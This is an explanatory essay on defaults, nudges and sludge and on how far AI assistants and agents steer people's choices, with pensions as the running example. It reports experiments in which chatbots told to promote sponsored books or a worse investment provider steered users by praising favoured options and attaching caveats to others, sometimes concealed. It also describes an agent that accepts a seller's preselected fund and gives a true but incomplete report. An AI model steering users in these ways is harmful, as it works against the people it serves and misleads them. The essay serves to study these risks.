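Unlike a reminder, a default works without prompting anyone to act. Once Ruth's employer has enrolled her in the pension scheme, she stays in it until she acts to leave. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied this inertia by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% top-up on savings would have. The researchers attribute most of the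 effect to people's tendency to put off effort and to the mental work of thinking through savings plans, neither of which is likely to disappear after a few months.

Even so, the effect of automatic enrolment shrinks over time, because it is measured against employees who aren't enrolled automatically, and most of them eventually join on their own. One chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* follows employees hired before their company introduced the policy. About 25% had joined the pension plan after one month, 55% after two months and 80% by the twentieth month.

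In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) found the same pattern in contributions, using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment clearly increased saving after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase was modest. Employees who have to sign up themselves start later but then contribute more. Automatic enrolment still made savings more equal, so it seems to matter most for people who would otherwise save least.

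The most complete accounting is *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), which covers nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. At each firm, it compares employees hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before, about 118,000 people in all. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, suggests that these policies raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%.

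The catching up that Choukhmane describes explains part of the difference. Employees also accepted the automatic increases far less often than the 85% that early work suggested. In a wider set of 21 firms, only 43% took the first increase and 29% the third. Many people changed jobs before they were fully entitled to their employer's contributions, and employees who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

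Nine firms are a small sample, and records from a large pension provider show workers accepting the increases at higher rates. When Choi and colleagues used those rates, the effect at the firms with automatic increases rose by 0.4% of income but remained well below the early estimates. "They are still great, just not as great as we thought," Choi told Adamczyk (2024) of Fortune magazine.

Borrowing may offset some of the remaining gain. In a review of the American evidence, Reuter notes that people finance some of the extra saving with debt. A worker who pays $500 more into her pension and owes $500 more on her credit card hasn't increased her net savings, although a trial that measured only pension accounts would show a gain.

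British employees have been less likely to leave. Choi and colleagues point out that opt-outs did not rise significantly when the minimum contribution went from 2% of income to 5% and then to 8%. But anyone who opted out also gave up an employer contribution that grew from 1% to 3%, so the increases did not test the default alone.

### Extra behaviour or relocated behaviour

The clearest measurements of substitution come from the vaccination trials in Saccardo and colleagues' study of why nudge effects vary. In early 2021, in a trial of 187,134 patients, UCLA Health, a large healthcare provider in California, texted a randomly chosen group a reminder to book a first COVID-19 vaccination there. Saccardo and colleagues also had the state's immunisation records, so they could see who had been vaccinated elsewhere.

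| Rise in vaccinations due to the reminder | Within four weeks | Within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

Text reminders led UCLA Health to give 28 more vaccinations per 1,000 people texted within four weeks. Without the reminder, 18 of those people would have been vaccinated elsewhere in that time, so the net gain was 10. By eight weeks it had fallen to five, too few to distinguish reliably from zero. The reminder mostly changed where and when people got vaccinated. Earlier vaccination is still valuable in a pandemic, but a trial that counted only vaccinations given at UCLA would have exaggerated the benefit several times over.

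Other trials show a similar pattern. Among the 123 that Saccardo and colleagues analysed, effects were about 4 percentage points larger when researchers counted only some of the ways a person could act, and about 7 points larger when they stopped counting within a week. Academic trials were more likely to do both, and they tended to recruit people who were already keener to act. Allowing for these differences reduces the gap in effects between academic and government trials in this sample from 5.7 points to 3.0, so publication bias may explain less of that gap than DellaVigna and Linos thought.

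A text message can remove a small obstacle but rarely changes anyone's mind, so its effect depends on how motivated people already are. Effects grew with the share of people who would have acted anyway, up to about 30%, and then levelled off or fell. UCLA's second reminder, sent to people who had still not booked eight days after their first invitation, raised vaccinations there by only 0.8 points. Patients in Republican-leaning counties, where people were on average less willing to have the vaccine, responded little or not at all.

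Saccardo and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that nudges seldom push people into things they don't want. It is less reassuring about nudges that influence which supplier people use. Someone who already intends to get vaccinated may not mind where, and is easy to redirect. The same goes for a saver who has decided to invest but has no strong view about funds. A public agency should subtract this kind of substitution from its results, but it may be a company's whole aim. If a pension company could get an assistant to list its fund first, it would profit from every customer it took from a rival, even if nobody saved more.

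### If the nudge comes every day

A nudge unit might write to the same person twice a year. Many people consult an assistant every day, so one conversation's influence may not have faded before the next begins. Suppose each conversation moves a user towards some option by an amount E, and a share r of everything built up so far survives until the next one. The total is E after one conversation, E + rE after two and E + rE + r²E after three. If the conversations continue, it approaches a limit:

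long-run total = E ÷ (1 − r)

When half the effect survives (r = 0.5), the limit is 2E, and when r = 0.9 it is 10E. If each conversation shifts the user by 1 point, daily contact would eventually shift the user by 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second. The larger shift builds more slowly, reaching 9 points only on the twenty-second day. If the user then stopped consulting the assistant, about half of that shift would be gone within a week.

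The formula assumes that the hundredth conversation adds as much as the first, but the energy reports contradict this. Once their effect was fading by only 10–20% a year, monthly reports should, according to the formula, have built up to more than 50 times the effect of a single report. Instead, the effect levelled off at around the fourth report.

Measurements of AI persuasion show even more clearly that the effects of repeated conversations can't keep adding up indefinitely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. One month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the effect fades at a constant rate, about 97% of it survives each day, so the effects of daily conversations would add up to roughly 33 times the effect of one. One conversation moved people by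 about 10 points on a 100-point scale, so daily conversations would eventually move them by about 330 points, which the scale doesn't allow.

A user's choices can shift only so far, and she may get bored or suspicious well before they reach that limit. She will also ask about different things on different days, and pushes in opposite directions cancel out. The calculation is most relevant to an assistant that always leans the same way, for example towards one company's products. Even then it is a poor guide to the eventual size of the shift, but it does show that a trial of a single conversation could considerably understate the influence of an assistant that someone uses every day. If users came to trust the assistant more over time, E itself could grow.

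### How long AI persuasion lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. People in the UK had text conversations about policy issues with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the researchers contacted them again a median of ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so about 14% of it was left. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so about 5% was left.

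Most of the influence had gone, but more remained than a constant rate of decay would predict. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, as the one-month result suggests, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The two studies used different AI models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested appeals for donations to the charity Save the Children, and about four and a half months later detected no remaining effect on giving.

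Studies with shorter follow-ups have found less decay. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system increased people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was as large after 14 days as immediately afterwards, though the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly half. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was slightly larger two weeks after the conversation than on the same day. That study had only about 50 participants and its two-week result was barely statistically significant, so the apparent growth is probably due to chance.

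Much less is known about whether the effects of deliberate manipulation last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with AI, had 1,035 participants but measured their beliefs only immediately afterwards.

Evidence on repeated contact is also thin. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. This design suits the question of whether effects add up, but everyone talked to an AI model, so there is no comparison group to show how opinions would have moved without one. More than 2,600 people had registered, and those who completed all four sessions may have been unusually receptive. A better test would randomly assign people to one conversation, daily conversations or none, and measure their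 opinions again months after the conversations ended.

Almost all of these studies measured opinions, which people can revise at any time. Some choices, such as where to eat, affect only one evening, but others stay in place after the opinion behind them has faded. If an assistant persuades Ruth that one pension fund is the best and she switches to it, she may forget every argument within a month. Her contributions will still go into that fund, possibly for thirty years, because staying in it requires no action.

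## How strongly AI assistants steer choices

The effect an assistant could have on Ruth's pension over thirty years depends first on how far it can shift her choice today, which varies widely with the method. An assistant can move a fund up its list, argue for it, or act as an agent and pick it for her. In experiments, moving an option up a list changed choices by a few percentage points, within the usual range for nudges. Arguing for an option changed them by roughly 14 to 34 points. Agents followed some simple cues on web pages more than nine times in ten.

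### Moving an option up the list

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared placement and persuasion directly. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, and participants expected to receive the book they picked. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have been no better or worse than the rest, and about 20% of people would have picked one without any promotion.

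The experiment had five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed books in a row that people could swipe through, with the sponsored one first. Every book kept its original description.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
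- Concealed persuasion: the instructions added that people should not notice.
- Labelled persuasion: participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, which lowered the effect only slightly.

The chatbots ran on five leading models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), and the results did not differ reliably between them.

With search placement, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, which is not reliably different from the 20% expected by chance. With chat placement, 26.8% did, which is reliably above chance but not reliably above the search figure. Coming first in the chatbot's row therefore seems to have added about 7 percentage points over chance, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 11.

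Like the order of Ruth's three funds, chat placement is a nudge under either definition, because the other books were one swipe away and nothing about them had changed. Its effect is also about as large as past nudge trials would suggest. It falls between the average of 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials and the 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, and is close to the 7.0 points in the units' few trials that redesigned a choice. The effect might be larger in a long list, because people who stop reading early never reach the options at the bottom.

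### Arguing for an option

When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. That is 34.4 percentage points more than with chat placement, although the books and layout were the same.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
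| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Effects with different starting rates are easier to compare as a share of the people who were still available to move, meaning those who would otherwise have chosen something else:

share moved = (share choosing the option with steering − share without) ÷ (100% − share without)

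Compared with chat placement, persuasion moved 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book (34.4 ÷ 73.2). The average nudge in the units' trials moved 1.7% of the people who would not otherwise have acted, and the average nudge in journals moved 12%. The 47% is a net figure, so it would understate the chatbot's influence if its enthusiasm also put some people off.

To find out how the chatbots steered readers toward sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues classified every book description in the persuasion transcripts. The chatbots effusively praised nearly all the sponsored books but rarely did so for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes far more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average. They rarely made outright false claims.

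Much of the chatbots' steering consisted of making unsponsored books sound less attractive. They attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because each chatbot chose its own tactics during the conversation. Praise was also so common that its separate effect is hard to estimate. Still, the finding points to a kind of steering that would be difficult to prove, because an assistant could tell a user only true things while mentioning the exit fee of every pension fund except one.

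Concealed persuasion was weaker. It moved 19% of the people who would have picked an unsponsored book, and 40.7% of participants ended up with a sponsored one. The gap in warnings between unsponsored and sponsored books narrowed from 55 points to 38, and the gap in flat, minimal descriptions from 42 points to 8, though the chatbots still wrote 29 more words on average about the sponsored books. Differences in wording like these account for over 90% of the drop. Secrecy therefore had a price, but concealed persuasion still added about twice as much to chat placement as chat placement had added to chance. (The researchers ran the two persuasion conditions a few weeks apart, so chance did not strictly decide who was in which.)

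### What people notice

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 22.3% said yes after open persuasion, and 14.6% after concealed persuasion. Those who had noticed bias identified the books the chatbot favoured with 80% accuracy in the first group and 68% in the second. The detection score in the table combines the two steps and counts people who noticed nothing as zero, so the scores are low mainly because few people suspected anything. The share who notice bias could be even lower outside an experiment, since nobody asks shoppers whether the assistant was biased.

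Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe similar behaviour in everyday tasks. They gave 179 people one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that put unlabelled advertisements in its answers, and one that labelled them. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The advertisements made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred the answers with advertisements and called them friendlier and more helpful. Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had completely "outsourced" them to it.

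These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, from groups of about 60, so they don't show how many choices the advertisements changed. But they suggest that users' ratings would be a poor way to detect the advertisements' influence. A company that checked only customer satisfaction might conclude that the advertisements had improved its product.

### Whether people stood by their choices

Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

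The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. With about 400 people per condition and about 35% keeping their book, the standard error of a difference is 3.4 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 9 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. "Conviction" also seems a strong word when about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot with a $2 offer, almost everyone took the cash.

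When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept one. Most people stood by their choice, but the steering mattered to some once they knew about it.

The dollar offer is the best evidence that the stakes were low. Few participants cared much which book they got, so they were easy to redirect, like the patients who didn't mind where they were vaccinated. The 61.2% figure shows how well a persuasive chatbot can steer that kind of choice, and it could be much lower for a laptop or a mortgage. But the sponsored books were random. A real advertiser could promote only the products that suited each reader, which should make persuasion easier.

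### Why nudge averages cannot bound persuasion

Persuasion can change what people believe about their options as well as how those options are presented. This may explain how it could move choices by 34 points, a larger shift than the nudge units' record would suggest for a change in presentation alone. A reader who learns that a novel is slow, or that it resembles one she loved, has a reason to choose differently. Even when that reason is false or one-sided, persuasion works through what she believes about the book.

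The nudge units' average effect comes mostly from letters, which give every recipient the same message and can't answer objections. Many people never finish reading them. Like the text reminders in Saccardo and colleagues' trials, the letters mainly help people do what they were already inclined to do. An argument can change what people are inclined to do, so low motivation doesn't limit it in the same way. The letters also had to get people to act when they could have done nothing, while everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, and choosing a sponsored one took no extra effort.

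The average effect found by nudge units is a reasonable guide to what an assistant can achieve through similar methods, such as reordering a list. It doesn't set an upper limit on what an assistant can achieve through persuasion, which is a different kind of influence from the nudges that were averaged.

### Financial advice, good and bad

Nobody can say that a participant picked the wrong novel. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, chose a problem with a right answer. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, convertible into real money at the end, and decided how much of it to put into an index fund every period. Investors then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of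 x units per period, the final value is proportional to:

Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

An investor who puts in 50 units gets 43.7 from A and 42.7 from B, so A is better. At 100 units, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Any rise or fall in the index multiplies both results by the same factor, so neither the market nor the investor's appetite for risk affects which provider is better.

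Some investors chose alone, and others could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for advice. The researchers told the chatbot which provider to promote, sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse, but gave it no arguments. Other investors talked to a human who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose a particular provider. The final sample had 3,700 participants, including those who played the advisers and the bank.

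| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. By the same formula as before, the chatbot steered 46% of the people who would have chosen correctly to the worse provider, almost the same share that open persuasion moved in the book experiment. The most common conversation contained only one message from the investor.

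The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people. Its lead over professional advisers was smaller, and when both promoted the worse provider, the difference could easily have been chance. Only 200 investors talked to professionals, so that comparison is rough. It suggests that a dishonest bank would gain little persuasive power by replacing its professional advisers with a chatbot. The bank would mainly gain the ability to reach more customers. Bank of America reports that its virtual assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, though Erica uses prewritten responses, not generative AI.

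Greubel and colleagues found that a chatbot could mislead even investors who chose well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. The researchers question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased advice. However, many of these investors may simply have looked for the lower management fee, a rule of thumb that gives the right answer for large investments. If so, people who had calculated which provider was better might have resisted the chatbot's advice.

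Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 9p on average, so investors had much less reason to check than someone deciding where to put a real pension. But real fee differences also look trivial at first, often a fraction of a percentage point a year, and become expensive only after decades of compounding.

### When an assistant improves the choice

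The same experiment contains some of the clearest evidence that assistants can help. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, the share choosing it rose by 23.6 points. The gain was greatest among the people who most needed help, those who invested 66 units or less. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly alone, probably because the low management fee misled them, compared with 74–86% when a chatbot promoted the better provider. That improvement is far larger than most nudges achieve.

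Greubel and colleagues did not give investors a chatbot free to recommend whichever provider it judged better. But when they asked the model to identify the better provider for 1,000 randomly drawn investments, it was right 99% of the time, so a chatbot giving its honest judgment would probably have helped investors about as much as the one that promoted the better provider. They also cite research by Choukhmane and others suggesting that following a language model's advice could bring households closer to standard recommendations about saving over a lifetime, depending on what the households ask.

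An assistant's skill at explaining a choice is therefore useful or harmful depending on what the assistant is told to promote. The investors saw the same interface and talked to the same model whether the hidden instruction favoured the better provider or the worse one.

Other experiments found less benefit. Chatbot users in the book study enjoyed the task more than search-page users did, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Models are better suited to choices with a computable answer than to guessing what someone will enjoy.

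### Steering that nobody requested

In the experiments on books and funds, researchers told the AI assistants to steer people's choices. The results show how much a company could steer people if it wanted to, but not what ordinary assistants do without such instructions.

Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describe an experiment in which they gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini without added instructions, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. For instance, the instructed version suggested that a customer looking for a black T-shirt "invest just a bit more". All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The instructed chatbot increased spending the most,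 by just over €1 per person.

The ordinary chatbots increased how much real money people spent, though nobody had asked them to. Zac and Gal attribute this to the products the chatbots showed. Amazon's search favours best-selling products, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which tend to cost more. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI or Google planning it. Tang and Shin note that models learn from internet text, where popular brands appear often.

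The extra spending did not buy better-rated items, although Amazon ratings are a crude measure of quality and may not show which shirt lasts longer. The exact amounts are uncertain because the 265 participants were split into four groups of only about 66 each. Chatbot users spent more than search users even though they trusted their source less, which suggests that scepticism may not protect consumers.

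Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed volunteers who shared their web browsing and conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It looked at brands that an assistant had recommended to someone who had shown no recent interest in them, and compared the seven days after the recommendation with similar periods two to four weeks earlier.

| Behaviour within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation |
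|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

These rises of 4.3, 2.4 and 1.0 points are much smaller than the effects in the laboratory, but large effects were also less likely in this setting because nobody had to choose anything and people could forget the conversation as soon as it ended. Neutral mentions of a brand had less than half the effect of recommendations. The order of brands in an answer made no reliable difference, which suggests that being on an assistant's shortlist matters more than being first on it.

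The main doubt is whether people were already interested in what they searched for. Someone planning to buy a running watch will look at watches whether or not an assistant names any. To check for this, Iannelli and Ai tracked similar brands that the same answer had left out, and searches for those rose by only 0.6 points. But a friend's praise for one brand might lead a user both to ask the assistant about it and to search for it later, and only random assignment could rule that out. The researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells services in this field. They do not disclose the size of their panel and could not see purchases.

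In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026), who works for a company in the field, concludes that conversation records alone can't support an estimate of persuasion. Of 317 real conversations, 67 concerned a purchase. The assistant suggested options, places to buy or preferences that depended on the user's needs in 52 of these, and never advised the user to drop or postpone the purchase. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none recorded whether the user bought anything.

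The strongest evidence on the size of the effect therefore comes from low-stakes experiments with chatbots instructed to steer people, while studies of ordinary assistants are either small or observational. Companies that run assistants could measure the effect of ordinary assistants by randomly varying which of several equally suitable products an assistant mentions, and which it mentions first, and recording what people buy.

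### When an agent makes the choice

An agent chooses in the user's place, so whatever influences the agent also influences what the user gets. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 AI models play a game that earlier researchers had designed for people. The player sees several baskets of prizes with hidden values, spends points to uncover some of them, and then picks a basket. Cherep and colleagues added nudges to the game to measure how much each one influenced the models.

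Without a nudge, people picked a certain basket 51% of the time. When the game preselected that basket, 88% of people accepted it. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted it every time. The gap between people and models was wider when the game suggested a basket at random after the player had already chosen one. People switched to the suggested basket 25% of the time, while many models switched 42–77% of the time. Most models also began their search at the row the game highlighted, even when another row was more informative.

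Following a cue can be reasonable. The preselected basket was usually a good one, and accepting it raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points and brought nearly all the models to a similar level. A random suggestion contains no information about which basket is better, which makes switching to it so readily harder to defend.

The strongest models in the study, GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did better, generally responding to the nudges about as much as people did. Their responses depended on how much they reasoned before acting. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time, and with more reasoning it accepted the default less often than people did. Longer reasoning takes more computing, so whoever pays for the agent has a reason to reduce it.

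*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), from a team that included the same three researchers, moved from a game with hidden numbers to shopping tasks and found that agents' choices were "easily bent by superficial cues". In September 2026, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Halimeh and colleagues sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery to buy six items for a meal, choosing between two products for each. On some pages, one product was already selected. On others, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so agents would have chosen the nudged product half the time if the nudge had no effect.

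| Nudge | Agents with reasoning switched off | Agents with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | about 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the social cue. Halimeh and colleagues explain this by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. A default works best on a chooser who doesn't stop to compare options, whereas a social cue has to be read and weighed before it can have an effect. The results varied widely between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, but it raised GPT-5.4-mini's response to the social cue from 91% to 99%.

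Calling the response to the label a weakness is only partly fair. The agents were told to choose their preferred products, with no guidance on price, taste or diet. If the label is true, a sensible shopper with so little to go on might follow it too. But the agents had no way to check the label, and nearly all of them followed it anyway. A better test would give the agent a clear preference from its user, such as the lowest price, and put the label on a product that costs more.

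Cheaper agents may be even easier to steer with defaults. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the grocery experiment for three "decision models", which pick from a list of options without generating text. These models kept the preselected product in 97.5–99.9% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 75–96%. A complete shopping trip took them about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, while a language model cost 60 to 280 times as much. That saving would be a strong reason to use decision models for routine purchases.

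### How a seller steers someone who never sees the page

Suppose Ruth tells an agent to move her pension into a low-cost fund that tracks world share prices. The agent opens a provider's website, where two funds fit that description. The provider has preselected the more expensive one and added a line about its satisfied customers. The agent keeps the preselected fund, completes the form, and reports that Ruth's money is now in a low-cost global fund. The report is accurate but doesn't mention the preselection or the line about customers, so Ruth has no reason to look for another option. If she had asked for the cheapest such fund, the agent would at least have had a rule for checking the provider's selection.

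A person on the same page might wonder why the box was already ticked, or close the site and ask a friend, but an agent acting alone has neither her suspicion nor a friend to ask. A seller could also test many versions of a page on an agent and keep the one that worked best, since 10,000 test purchases would cost about $12 at the prices in Kaltenpoth and colleagues' experiment. If thousands of customers used agents based on the same model, the best version would probably work on most of those agents.

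Sellers may already be adapting. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They use "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that influences AI agents without making the page noticeably worse for people. To look for such changes, they had an AI model decide whether to select or pass over each listing, and then measured how far the listing's text helped a second model predict that decision:

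information in the text = log₂(probability given to the actual decision with the text) − log₂(probability given to it without the text)

If the second model gives the actual decision a 50% chance without the text and an 80% chance with it, the text contains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68 bits of usable information. Text that raised the chance to 100% would contain 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the actual decision from 78% to 86%. In a survey, the later listings were no more informative to human readers than the earlier ones.

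Writing with AI does not seem to explain the change, because when the researchers had a model rewrite old listings, the figure rose by only 0.019 bits. But decisions can become more predictable without becoming more favourable, since some listings may have become easier to reject. The timing also only partly fits deliberate steering. The figure first jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot could not yet read live listings and sellers had little to gain from writing for it. The figure then declined, and its second rise, after ChatGPT gained live web search in October 2024, fits deliberate steering better.

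Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that sellers acted on purpose, and many may just have copied the wording of successful rivals. Among recent listings that the model would select, those with more machine-usable information also had more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales. After allowing for the seller and the listing's age, one extra bit was associated with 15.5% more reviews, so the average rise of 0.143 bits would correspond to about 2% more. That increase is modest and might not come from agents at all. The grocery experiments show that agents respond to cues, and the Etsy data suggest that pages are changing in ways that matter to machines, but neither tracked actual purchases made by agents for customers.

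## Sludge and unwanted friction

A seller that has steered a customer into signing up can keep her by making it tedious to leave. A pension provider, for example, might accept new members online but release their money only after a phone call and a posted form. Members can still withdraw their money, but doing so is tiresome. Behavioural scientists call such friction sludge, though they disagree about what else the word covers.

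### Why small obstacles matter

In *Nudge, not sludge*, an editorial in *Science*, Thaler (2018) used "sludge" for activities that amount to "nudging for evil". In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) defined it as "excessive or unjustified frictions" and urged governments and companies to measure the sludge they create. In one of his invented cases, a television network lets customers subscribe with one click but cancel only by phone, after a long wait and a series of questions.

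Both drew on a wider concern with administrative burden, the work of dealing with an institution. Sunstein takes three kinds of burden from the policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan: finding out what you are entitled to, spending time claiming it, and putting up with frustration, stigma or humiliation. Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, or about 30 hours each. Some of that work was necessary, so a burden is not always sludge.

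People also underestimate how much a small task will put them off. Sunstein describes a study of mail-in rebates in which participants thought they had about an 80% chance of sending the form within 30 days, but 31% did. Telling people about earlier groups' low rates made no difference, and neither did two reminders, a standard tool of nudge units. Removing the need to print and sign a page raised the rate to about 54%.

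Customers' optimism about cancelling helps explain why competition doesn't get rid of sludge. A customer who is sure she will cancel after the free trial has no reason to check how hard cancelling is.

### Three definitions and three cases

Sunstein's article counts excessive friction as sludge. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) compares the definitions of other researchers, who count only friction that keeps people from doing something that would benefit them. Thaler added a motive when he told Quartz that sludge has two marks, "friction and bad intentions". In business, the bad intention is usually to profit from the friction.

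| Case | Is the friction excessive? | Does it harm the person? | Does someone profit from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Not if it prevents enough bad purchases | Rarely | No, the seller loses sales |
| Benefits form | Depends on what the checks achieve | Yes, if an eligible person gives up | Usually not, though the agency may save money |
| Hard-to-cancel subscription | Yes | Yes | Yes |

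In 1972, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, imposed a cooling-off period on door-to-door sales to give buyers time to change their minds. In his article, Sunstein classes cooling-off periods as nudges that promote deliberation. Newall points out that in a later book Sunstein counts helpful friction as sludge too, which makes it harder to say that sludge should be reduced.

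The benefits form is the hardest case. Officials may have written a confusing form without meaning to deter anyone, so it wouldn't count as sludge under a definition that requires profit or bad intentions. If harm to the person is enough, even a sensible form would count, because it will make some eligible people give up. To judge whether the friction is excessive, we have to weigh those people against the ineligible claims the form stops. Sunstein imagines automatic enrolment that reaches 200,000 eligible people who would otherwise miss out, along with 200,001 people who don't qualify. Someone who only counted errors would keep the form, because it leads to one fewer. Someone who thinks it is worse for a poor family to go without help than for a slightly less poor one to receive it would scrap the form.

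The most useful definition of sludge is excessive friction, because an auditor can apply it without knowing anyone's motives. But a company could count its own extra revenue as a benefit that justifies the friction, so the definition works for companies only if the auditor counts just the benefits to customers or the public.

Newall argues that any definition of "sludge" based on friction is too narrow. He would extend the term to every technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment. He cites a Behavioural Insights Team finding about gambling websites where customers could choose a monthly deposit limit from a menu that went up to £100,000. When the team replaced the menu with an empty box, the average limit fell by 40%. The menu added no friction but encouraged people to risk more. The example is good, but another term already covers such techniques.

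### Dark patterns and the Amazon Prime case

Dark patterns are interface designs that benefit a company by tricking or pressuring people into choices they didn't intend. They partly overlap with sludge. A government website full of broken links is sludge, but it doesn't trick anyone. A pre-ticked box accepting marketing emails is a dark pattern, and the problem is that agreeing takes no effort.

In the best-known American case, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. At checkout, shoppers saw a large orange button that mentioned free shipping and started a Prime trial, and a much less noticeable blue link to decline the trial.

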